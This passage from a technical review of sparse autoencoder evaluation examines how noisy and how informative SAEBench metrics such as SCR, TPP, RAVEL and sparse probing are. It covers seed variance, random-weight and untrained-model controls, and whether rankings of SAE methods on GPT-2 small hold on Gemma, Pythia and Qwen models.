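In the comparison of different architectures, scores for reconstruction, autointerp, both kinds of probing and RAVEL improved during training. But SCR with ten deleted latents got worse on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 50 or more deleted latents, SCR and TPP fell on all four SAEs. A researcher relying on the scores that fell would conclude that training had made the SAEs worse.

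A falling score could be correct if training spread each concept over more latents. But that should lower TPP the most when few latents are deleted, and TPP with ten or fewer deletions rose on all four SAEs. So the decline during training is not an argument against TPP at its standard setting of ten deletions. The objection to that setting is that its scores are noisy and nearly unrelated to true quality.

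The correlations with MCC on artificial data, for features that the SAEs could be expected to learn, were:

| Measure | 10 latents deleted | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With 500 deletions, better dictionaries tend to get worse SCR scores. With ten deletions, SCR correlates with dictionary quality about as well as probing does, but a perfect dictionary still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built that dictionary from the 4,096 most common features and gave it their exact activations.

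The fixed number of deletions may be the cause. A perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so most of the ten deletions remove something else. Making 500 deletions may also delete the latent for the concept the classifier is supposed to detect. An SAE that spreads this concept over many latents would lose less of it and could score higher. Chanin did not test this explanation.

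TPP fails in a different way. With ten deletions, it correlated more strongly with SAE quality for features the SAEs probably lacked (0.42) than for features they should have learned (−0.03). With 500 deletions, TPP rises with quality on the artificial data but falls during training on Gemma, so the two tests give conflicting results.

SCR's correlation with quality also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the artificial data, but this is weaker evidence against SCR than it appears because each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. Even if scores were unrelated to quality, a correlation of at least 0.90 would occur about 4% of the time, and −0.10 is indistinguishable from zero.

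Karvonen and colleagues view SCR more favorably. They single out SCR and absorption as measures that clearly separate architectures, with Matryoshka ahead of the others by 30% to 40%. Evaluation noise is too small to explain a lead of that size. The 65k Gemma SAE in the audit scores 0.263 with 20 deletions, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, more than twice the minimum reliable difference of 0.031.

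The audit's findings partly agree with this. With two to 20 deletions, SCR varied at least 3.5 times as much between the four SAEs as between checkpoints, compared with 2.6 times for RAVEL and at least 5.4 times for sae-probes. The disagreement is about whether a higher SCR score means a better dictionary. It may for Matryoshka, since this architecture also recovered the known features best. But SCR alone is weak evidence of a better dictionary, and Matryoshka's lack of a lead on Pythia-160M is equally weak evidence that it works less well on a small model.

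There appears to be no published reply to the audit, and researchers still use both scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, reports SCR and TPP with 20 deletions, including on Pythia-160M. In their November study of models retrained on their own text, Gupte and colleagues treat the two scores as supporting evidence for probing. On Gemma, the damage measured by TPP changed sign between generations and layers. They attribute such disagreements to the measures capturing different properties, but the audit suggests that TPP itself may be unreliable.

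### Choosing between variants of one architecture

Most new SAE methods are small changes to an existing one, and such differences are much harder to detect. The four Matryoshka variants that Chanin trained differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, the software drew at random for each training step. The three training seeds made it possible to divide the variation in every score into three parts:

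$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}}=\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}}+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the variants' average scores, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance within a training run. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, so Chanin treats a share above 0.20 as a clear signal.

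Only seven of 34 scores passed. Four were reconstruction measures. The other three, at 0.25 to 0.27, were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. For the original sparse probing test with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. If someone trained each variant only once, differences between the variants' scores on this test would mostly reflect the seed.

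For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten deletions, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. Chanin notes that this is no more than chance would produce. If the four variants were equally good, all three seeds would have different best variants 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Agreement between seeds is more informative, because nine scores had the same best variant for all three seeds, compared with about two expected by chance.

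Measures that each give consistent results across seeds can still rank SAEs differently. The variant with one nested size per step scored better on the reconstruction measures, while the variant with two scored better on sae-probes with five latents. Across the more informative scores, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs of different architectures.

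These results don't prove that the measures are faulty, because the four variants may be almost equally good at everything except reconstruction. Either way, a small lead from one training run is not enough to choose a variant.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which Chanin co-wrote after the audit, provides an example of stronger evidence. It reports only sae-probes and RAVEL from SAEBench, with three training seeds for its new method, BeFOND, and five for each newly trained baseline. BeFOND identifies active latents in repeated steps instead of a single pass. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.789 on one-latent probing and Matryoshka scored 0.774, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The minimum reliable difference for these numbers of seeds is about 0.004, so the gap of 0.015 is well beyond the variation between training runs.

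Training several seeds at every setting takes a lot of compute. Comparing methods across the range of L0 values that Karvonen and colleagues recommend is a partial substitute. If two methods were equally good and the results at six L0 values were independent, one of them would lead at all six only about 3% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because SAEs trained on the same data in the same order may share a lucky or unlucky start.

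For GPT-2 small, the audit measured only the noise from repeated evaluation, not the variation between training seeds, which on Gemma often mattered more than the variant. Choi and colleagues' sets for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M include three training seeds, which could help fill this gap.

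## Telling the model's effect from the dictionary's

When GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B get different scores and the gap is larger than the noise, the cause could still be the language model, the SAE or the test. Controls narrow this down by changing one of these and keeping the others fixed. The control that takes the least compute damages an existing SAE, so it needs no training. The next two require training a few new SAEs, either on an untrained copy of the language model or with some of the SAEs' own weights frozen at random values. Comparing several language models, or SAEs from several makers, takes the most compute unless someone has already published suitable SAEs.

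### Damaging the dictionary

Chanin ran the two damaged versions of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, one with a shuffled decoder and one with random weights, on all six measures in the audit. These are the average scores over three runs:

| Measure | Real SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
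| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first three measures don't use the decoder, so decoders can't explain a difference between two models' SAEs on any of them. SCR and RAVEL collapse, as they should. TPP seems to collapse too, but its scores vary so much between runs that its drop of 0.042 is just short of the minimum reliable difference for three runs, about 0.048.

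To explain a gap between two models, a researcher has to damage both SAEs. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the real SAEs' scores and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores with random weights, then

$$s_1-s_2=(r_1-r_2)+\big[(s_1-r_1)-(s_2-r_2)\big]$$

The first part of the gap exists before the SAEs have learned anything. Suppose the real SAEs score 0.81 and 0.72 on the two language models, and the random SAEs score 0.74 and 0.66. Then 0.08 of the 0.09 gap comes from the language models and the test, and only 0.01 from SAE training. If both random SAEs scored 0.70 instead, the whole gap would come from training. That could mean that one SAE is better, or that one model's concepts are easier for any SAE to learn.

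Chanin damaged only the Gemma SAE, so the random score for GPT-2 small is still missing. Measuring it would take little time, since sparse probing, autointerp, SCR and TPP together take 20 minutes per SAE on Gemma-2-2B after setup, according to SAEBench's published timings.

RAVEL needs a different baseline because both damaged SAEs reconstruct poorly, which pushes their scores well below 0.5. The real SAE's score with no latents copied works better. Chanin had to patch SAEBench's RAVEL code, which crashes with version 5.6.2 of Hugging Face's Transformers library.

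### Training on an untrained copy of the model

An untrained copy of a model has the same architecture and processes the same text, but it has learned nothing. Karvonen and colleagues trained two sets of 16k TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one on the fully trained model and one on its initial weights, using 100 million tokens for each.

The probe ceiling was 94% on the finished model and 84% on the untrained one. The finished model's SAEs also did much better on sparse probing and SCR. The untrained model's SAEs did about as well as its raw channels, or worse. On autointerp, the finished model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the untrained model's. They scored lower on TPP, but Karvonen and colleagues consider the TPP comparison misleading.

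Loss recovered is meaningless for an untrained model, which predicts badly with or without an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues instead used the KL divergence $D$, a measure of how far a change moves the model's predictions from the original ones:

$$\text{KL score}=1-\frac{D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_{\text{zero}}}$$

$D_{\text{SAE}}$ is the divergence when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $D_{\text{zero}}$ is the divergence when zeros replace them. The finished model's SAEs had the better KL score even though they moved the predictions further. For example, a $D_{\text{SAE}}$ of 0.2 and a $D_{\text{zero}}$ of 10 give a score of 0.98, while values of 0.05 and 0.2 give 0.75. A comparison between models should report both divergences.

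Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model's actual starting weights;
- new random weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained tables for reading tokens in and writing them out.

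They also ran the trained models on noise, replacing each token's input vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred. This left nothing consistent for a latent to respond to.

The SAEs used TopK with an L0 of 32, had 64 latents per activation dimension, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were then scored with a test called fuzzing. In this test, Llama-3.1-70B was given a description and a text with some tokens marked, and classified whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5.

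For Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise version stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random scores was wider for the smallest models. A good autointerp score is therefore weaker evidence of learned concepts in a large model than in a small one.

The scores also rose with model size, for the random models as well as the trained ones. Random models have learned nothing, so learning can't explain the rise in their scores. Heap and colleagues suspect SAE width is the cause. At 64 latents per activation dimension, the SAEs grow from about 49,000 latents on Pythia-160M to 262,000 on Pythia-6.9B, and wider SAEs tend to have more specific latents. Without the random models, readers could easily have concluded that larger models learn more interpretable concepts.

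Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may partly explain why their results differ from those of Heap and colleagues. SAEBench uses detection, where the judge decides which texts activate a latent, instead of fuzzing, where it decides whether the marked tokens do. The scoring method can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also ran detection and again found similar scores for trained and random models. The two groups' SAEs also differ. On Pythia-1B, those of Heap and colleagues are eight times as wide.

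The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found autointerp scores to be close. The large differences that Karvonen and colleagues found were on sparse probing and SCR, which Heap and colleagues did not test.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from random models. For each latent, they computed how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

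$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 2.08. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random models. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent fired on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis lessons, patient simulators and Asics shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe and gets a good autointerp score.

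This entropy measure could test whether GPT-2 small's high autointerp score comes from simpler latents. It needs to be read alongside the autointerp score, because latents from the noise version also had high entropy. Latents with both high entropy and high autointerp scores appeared mainly in the trained model. GPT-2 and Gemma also split words differently, which affects how many distinct tokens a concept covers.

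Comparing untrained copies of GPT-2 and Gemma helps explain a gap between the trained models' scores. If the untrained copies differ by as much, the gap probably doesn't come from what the models learned, but if the gap appears only after training, it probably does. This doesn't require GPT-2's original starting weights, because drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gives an untrained copy of any model.

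### Fixing part of the dictionary at random

The reverse control keeps the trained language model and prevents part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried three versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value has to stay at or above 0.8.
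- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They tested SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension and took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens with an A100 data-center graphics card.

They conclude that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. No single random version achieved all three scores, however. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, using the better random starting values for each version:

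| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, which does badly on RAVEL. Probing uses only the encoder, which trained normally in this version, so the SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer test. It scores well below the fully trained SAE. The gap with five latents is 0.118, almost the same as the 0.114 between Chanin's real and random SAEs. The fully trained SAE also does better on autointerp, where it averaged 0.90, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

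The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on RAVEL, but it is less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a direction the SAE would benefit from learning, perpendicular to $r$. The latent can move to

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,f$$

This satisfies the constraint and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction almost never starts with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but a latent may not need to be that similar to be useful.

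They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which caps the similarity with $f$ at 0.31, the RAVEL score was still 0.681. With no movement allowed, it fell to 0.554, not far above the 0.5 that requires no separation. A little decoder learning therefore seems to be enough for a good RAVEL score.

At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on RAVEL, including the fully trained SAEs. The random versions match the trained ones there only because none of the versions work, possibly because the model has already moved the facts to a later token.

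The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The remaining comparisons had only three seeds each, so they are weak evidence that the versions are equally good. The results support the narrower conclusion that a high score alone doesn't prove that an SAE has learned much.

How much a score depends on SAE training may also vary between models. When the probe used five latents, the best random version of a BatchTopK SAE scored 6.0% below the trained one at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 7.9% below at layer 19, but only 3.0% below on Llama-3-8B. The Llama SAEs have more latents (131,072, compared with 73,728 for Gemma), which may help their random versions by giving the probe more to choose from. A high probing score on Llama is therefore less informative about its SAE than the same score on Gemma.

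### Two models from one family, with one maker's dictionaries

Gemma Scope allows a comparison of two language models with less variation in everything else. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B share a vocabulary, and Google DeepMind trained JumpReLU SAEs for both. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated these SAEs at three layers of each model, and the depths match closely:

| Language model | Layers | Share of the model completed |
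|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 12, 19 | 23%, 50%, 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9, 20, 31 | 24%, 50%, 76% |

On both models, wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and autointerp but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Both models also had higher sparse probing scores at later layers, while unlearning worked best at earlier layers.

Someone choosing an SAE width on the 2B model can therefore expect much the same trade-off on the 9B model. The evidence is stronger for absorption than for SCR and TPP, given the audit's findings about those two. Finding a similar trade-off in both models doesn't show whether their absolute scores agree.

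It also does not establish that the trends hold on GPT-2 small. Gemma-2-2B has 21 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, a much larger gap than the 3.5 times between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The two Gemma models also differ in more than size, because Google trained the 9B model on four times as much text. An SAE of a given width is also narrower relative to the larger model's activations. A 16k SAE has 7.1 latents per activation dimension on Gemma-2-2B and 4.6 on Gemma-2-9B. To match the ratio of a 65k SAE on the smaller model, an SAE on the larger model would need about 102,000 latents, and the closest available width is 131k.

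Some properties do change with size within the family. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) searched 16k Gemma Scope SAEs at every layer for latents that respond almost exclusively to one complete word. It found about 77 across all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, but only about 23 across all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs for both models have the same maker and width, so the language model is a plausible cause of the difference.

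GPT-2 small seems to continue the trend, with 364 such latents in Bloom's SAEs. But these SAEs come from another maker, use ReLU and are 50% wider, so only the two Gemma models provide a clean comparison. Single-word latents defined this strictly also can't explain GPT-2 small's high autointerp score at layer 6, because they make up about 0.1% of all latents in Bloom's SAEs and 91% of them are in layer 0.

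### Several makers' dictionaries for one model

The last control compares SAEs that different groups trained on the same language model. If their scores differ by as much as the scores for different language models do, the score difference between the language models is hard to interpret.

Cho and colleagues compared the effects of removing a single-token latent's contribution from the residual stream. For this part of the study, they identified single-token latents by how closely their decoder directions match the model's vector for a word. Removing one usually lowered the model's score for that word. The effect was significant in 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and dictionary.

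They also measured recovery, the share of latents whose word's rank gets no more than twice as bad after the removal. They computed the rank with the logit lens, which reads a prediction directly from a middle layer. High recovery means the rest of the activation still encodes the word, so the latents were partly redundant.

Recovery was 96% to 98% with Llama Scope SAEs and 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2. Cho and colleagues attribute this difference to the SAE family, but their full-depth tests used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it. The language model could equally be the cause. Their better evidence comes from two models that each have SAEs from two sources:

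| Language model | Community BatchTopK SAEs | Gemma Scope SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 68.4% | 90.8% |

The two language models have almost the same recovery with the BatchTopK SAEs but differ by 20 percentage points with the Gemma Scope SAEs. A study that used only the Gemma Scope SAEs might have concluded that Gemma-3-1B stores words more redundantly.

Comparing SAEs from a single maker also doesn't isolate the model's effect if the maker changed its training method between releases. The original Gemma Scope covers only Gemma 2, so the SAEs for Gemma-3-1B presumably come from Gemma Scope 2. According to Chanin, that collection includes Matryoshka SAEs that draw their nested sizes at random during training. This change in method might account for part of the 20-point difference.

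Cho and colleagues also matched latents for the same words in SAEs from both sources, giving 627 pairs on the two Gemma models. Removing the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers more than removing its match, with an effect size of 0.36 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the same result in every pair. It also lowered the word's rank more, but the effect size was much smaller, at 0.12.

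To test whether the activation function explained the first comparison, Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width, 18k, at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. If it did, removing the TopK latent should have lowered the word's rank more. Across 142 latents, removing the JumpReLU latent lowered it more, with an effect size of 0.20. They conclude that the remaining candidates are other parts of the training recipe, such as the training text and the width.

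This interpretation is reasonable but tentative. The second comparison covers a single early layer, and its result is only modestly significant (p = 0.036). TopK and BatchTopK also choose their active latents differently, so one is an imperfect substitute for the other. The evidence that SAEs from different sources behave differently on the same model is stronger than the evidence for why they do.

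The same problem affects comparisons between Bloom's ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope. Cho and colleagues measured a recovery of 26.8% for GPT-2 small, 44 points below Gemma-2-2B. But changing only the SAEs moved recovery on Gemma-3-1B by 22 points, half that gap. The GPT-2 figure also comes from one layer, while the Gemma-2-2B figure covers all 26. Bloom's SAEs differ from Gemma Scope in activation function, width and training text, and the study didn't test another developer's SAEs on GPT-2 small, so we can't tell how much these differences matter.

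Earlier results suggest that a sparse autoencoder's score can depend a lot on who trained it. In Chaudhary and Geiger's RAVEL study of GPT-2 small, scores differed by about 30 points between autoencoders from different makers.

Published SAEs are enough for a better comparison. For GPT-2 small, Bloom's layer 7 SAE and OpenAI's layer 6 SAE take the same activations as input. Gemma Scope and the SAEBench suite both include SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Scoring two SAEs on each model gives four possible comparisons between GPT-2 and Gemma. If Gemma scores higher in all four, and by more than the gap between the two SAEs on either model, the language model is the more likely cause. If which model scores higher depends on the pair of SAEs, the difference can't be attributed to the model.

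## Testing whether a ranking found on GPT-2 holds on larger models

Training methods can rank in the same order on different language models even when their absolute scores differ. Few studies have compared the same methods on both GPT-2 small and a larger model, and in those studies, whether the same method ranks first on both models depends on the measure.

### Comparing two rankings

A fair test has six steps:

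1. Train the same methods on both language models, with the same text, number of tokens and rule for choosing the width.
2. Measure each SAE's L0 on the evaluation text and interpolate the scores to shared L0 values.
3. Rank the methods separately on each measure.
4. Treat two methods as tied if their scores differ by less than the minimum reliable difference.
5. For every pair of methods, note whether the two language models agree on the better one, disagree or have a tie.
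6. Summarize the counts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

The version of tau that allows for ties is

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

$C$ is the number of method pairs that rank in the same order on both models, and $D$ is the number that rank in opposite orders. $T_1$ counts the pairs tied only on the first model, and $T_2$ those tied only on the second. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/21, or about 0.095.

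The second step guards against ranking reversals caused by sparsity alone. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that other methods beat ReLU on five of the eight measures. But at a width of 65k and an L0 above 200, ReLU did best on one-latent probing.

Ties can lower tau even when nothing has reversed. Below an L0 of 100, the reconstruction order on Gemma-2-2B is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most methods are about level, with P-anneal and ReLU behind. Suppose the first five are exactly tied there and P-anneal stays ahead of ReLU. The two orders then have 11 agreements, no reversals and 10 ties:

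$$\tau_b=\frac{11-0}{\sqrt{11\times 21}}=0.72$$

The three counts should therefore appear next to tau, because a tau of 0.71 that comes from three reversals might be a reason to expect a different winner, while a tau of 0.72 that comes from ties is not.

When only a few methods are compared, their rankings on GPT-2 and a larger model can match by chance. Unrelated rankings of two methods are identical half the time, and unrelated rankings of three are identical one time in six. It takes at least four methods to make a perfect match by chance rarer than one in 20. With seven methods, unrelated rankings order four or fewer pairs differently only 3.5% of the time, so a Kendall's tau of at least 0.62 is good evidence of a real relationship.

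A low tau, on the other hand, doesn't prove that the true order has changed. In Chanin's artificial data, one-latent probing put about three-quarters of SAE pairs in the right order. Suppose it did equally well on two language models with the same true ranking, and its errors on one were independent of its errors on the other. The measured rankings would agree on $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of pairs, for a tau of only 0.25. A researcher can therefore also compute tau between two training seeds or two layers of the same language model. If tau between models is no lower than this, there is no evidence that changing the model affects the ranking.

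When Pythia-160M stands in for GPT-2 small, tau also limits how far the indirect comparison can go wrong. A pair can only reverse between GPT-2 and Gemma if it reverses between GPT-2 and Pythia or between Pythia and Gemma. Without ties, this means

$$\tau_{\text{GPT-2, Gemma}}\ \ge\ \tau_{\text{GPT-2, Pythia}}+\tau_{\text{Pythia, Gemma}}-1$$

Two reversed pairs in the first comparison give a tau of 0.81, and three in the second give 0.71. At most five pairs can therefore be reversed between the first and last rankings, so the tau between those two rankings is at least 0.52.

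### Reconstruction

The evidence that rankings carry over is strongest for reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found consistent reconstruction trends on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Their paper shows the Pythia scores only as plots and reports no tau, so the strength of the agreement is uncertain. They published their results on Neuronpedia, so someone could calculate tau without training or evaluating any SAEs.

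Some earlier comparisons used GPT-2 itself. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reported better reconstruction for BatchTopK than for TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. OpenAI's researchers, who introduced the TopK SAE in 2024, found in work on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 that it reconstructed activations better than ReLU. Both results agree with the SAEBench order on Gemma, but each covers only one pair of methods, so a match on either pair is weak evidence. The Rational SAE's function also reduced the error of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

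*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) reports a wider test. An AbsTopK SAE keeps the K activations largest in absolute value, so a latent can be negative as well as positive. In one of the paper's examples, a single latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman", where an ordinary SAE would need two. The paper compares AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The AbsTopK SAEs reconstructed best on most of them.

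The comparison with TopK is fairer than the one with JumpReLU. To get JumpReLU scores at different sparsities, Zhu and colleagues changed the threshold by hand instead of training an SAE for each sparsity. The rest of the SAE had adapted to the original threshold, so changing it probably made JumpReLU's reconstructions worse.

### AbsTopK's ranking on GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

The same SAEs provide the most direct test of whether a GPT-2 ranking holds on the other measures. Zhu and colleagues published scores for all three methods on six of these measures. The table applies the tau formula to the scores without treating small gaps as ties. Each model was scored at two layers, so each comparison between models is an average over the possible pairs of layers. The absorption comparisons use only layer 6 of GPT-2 because all three methods scored the same at layer 8.

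| Measure | Between GPT-2's two layers | Between Gemma's two layers | GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 small and Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TPP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sparse probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| RAVEL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorption | – | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlearning | −1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

On RAVEL and absorption, the order of methods on GPT-2 is the same as at one Gemma layer and the reverse of the order at the other. The average rank correlation is zero because Gemma's two layers disagree with each other, so it is not evidence that a different method works better on the larger model. The same is true of unlearning, where GPT-2's two layers give opposite orders. A study that tested only one layer per model could have found either perfect agreement or a complete reversal.

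Some of the GPT-2 scores are also hard to trust. At layer 8, GPT-2's RAVEL scores range from 0.48 to 0.51, which an SAE can get without separating any attributes. The unlearning scores are doubtful too, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M did so badly on multiple-choice questions that Zhu and colleagues left them out of a different experiment. For absorption, they used stricter thresholds than SAEBench's published settings, including a minimum share of 0.4 for the absorbing latents instead of zero. Their GPT-2 absorption scores are therefore comparable with their own Gemma scores but not with those from other papers.

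AbsTopK's lead on SCR and TPP is much more consistent. It comes first on both measures in all eight layers tested, including the two from Pythia-70M. On SCR, it leads the second-placed method by 0.03 to 0.07. The minimum reliable difference on GPT-2 small, taken from Chanin's audit, is 0.020, so the lead is larger than the evaluation noise if the scores for these SAEs are about as noisy as those on GPT-2 small.

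However, both tests may favor AbsTopK. They delete a fixed number of latents, and one AbsTopK latent can cover two opposite concepts, so deleting 20 of them could remove as much as deleting 40 ordinary latents. That advantage would appear on a language model of any size, so AbsTopK's consistent lead doesn't necessarily mean that it separates concepts better. Chanin's doubts about SCR and TPP also apply here.

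On sparse probing, AbsTopK scores highest, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, at both layers tested on GPT-2 small, and the order is the same on Gemma-2-2B. The gaps between neighbors on GPT-2 are 0.02, less than the minimum reliable difference of 0.024, so AbsTopK ties with JumpReLU and JumpReLU ties with TopK. But AbsTopK scores 0.04 higher than TopK, which is a reliable difference. An ordinary ranked list can't show both ties and this difference, so the procedure counts pairs instead.

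The probing order does not hold on Qwen3-4B, where AbsTopK leads TopK by only 0.01 at layer 18 and trails it by 0.03 at layer 20. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) also compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. With the usual encoder, TopK scored 0.731 and AbsTopK 0.690, although more than 90% of the latents in each SAE were dead. AbsTopK's probing lead seems to carry over from GPT-2 to Gemma but not to Qwen.

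Size is only one possible reason. Qwen3-4B has less than twice as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B, and it comes from a different developer. L0 also differs between the models. Zhu and colleagues set K to about a tenth of the activation size, which gives 76 on GPT-2 small, 230 on Gemma-2-2B and 256 on Qwen3-4B. Each SAE still activates about 0.6% of its latents per token. Nobody has established whether matching the number or the proportion of active latents is better for comparing rankings.

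### Matryoshka's lead on Gemma and its absence on Pythia

Matryoshka leads on five measures on Gemma-2-2B (absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL), but it doesn't lead on SCR on Pythia-160M. This is the clearest reported case of a ranking not holding across models. Karvonen and colleagues also report different patterns on Pythia for absorption, sparse probing and TPP, but they don't say whether Matryoshka lost its lead on those. The pattern can change while the same method still leads, for example if scores peak at a different L0.

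Width probably doesn't explain the missing lead. On Gemma, Matryoshka's SCR score generally improved as the SAE grew from 4k to 65k latents, while most other methods got worse. A small model might hide the advantage if its SAEs were too narrow, but both models had SAEs of the same three widths. Relative to activation size, Pythia's were three times as wide. (The paper's text calls Matryoshka the only architecture whose disentanglement improves with width, but a caption in its appendix reports that ReLU's SCR score improved too, from a much lower starting point.)

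Matryoshka SAEs can also do best on small activation vectors, as they did on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, which are the same size as Pythia-160M's. However, those activations have a built-in hierarchy that suits Matryoshka SAEs. They would help less on Pythia if it represents fewer such hierarchies than Gemma, but nobody has tested this.

Reconstruction rankings carry over best from Pythia to Gemma, but they would have been a poor guide to Matryoshka, which ranks fifth of seven in reconstruction on Gemma at low L0. A researcher who compared methods by reconstruction on Pythia could have predicted the reconstruction order on Gemma fairly well and still discarded Matryoshka, which leads on five other measures. Adding SCR would not have helped, because the Pythia SCR scores gave no sign of Matryoshka's lead on Gemma.

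It is unknown whether Matryoshka leads on GPT-2 small, but Choi and colleagues' matched set could help answer this. The set shares ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka with the SAEBench suite. If these four methods rank the same way in both sets on Pythia-160M, the bound on tau applies, and Pythia can link the GPT-2 results to the Gemma results. However, four methods make only six pairs, so a single reversal lowers tau by 0.33.

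### Newer methods on sparse probing

Two methods from 2026 change how an SAE chooses its latents, and both papers use sparse probing as their main test. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) includes GPT-2 small, which most recent work leaves out. The paper's matched filter SAE applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, projects the result onto each of its unit-length directions, and keeps the K largest values. It reconstructs the transformed activation from the same directions, then uses a second learned transformation to map the reconstruction back to the original activation space.

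They trained these SAEs on layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. On both models, the new SAEs beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing test, while on sae-probes the gains were marginal. The winner on SAEBench therefore didn't change, but the opponents did:

| Language model | Published SAEs used for comparison |
|---|---|
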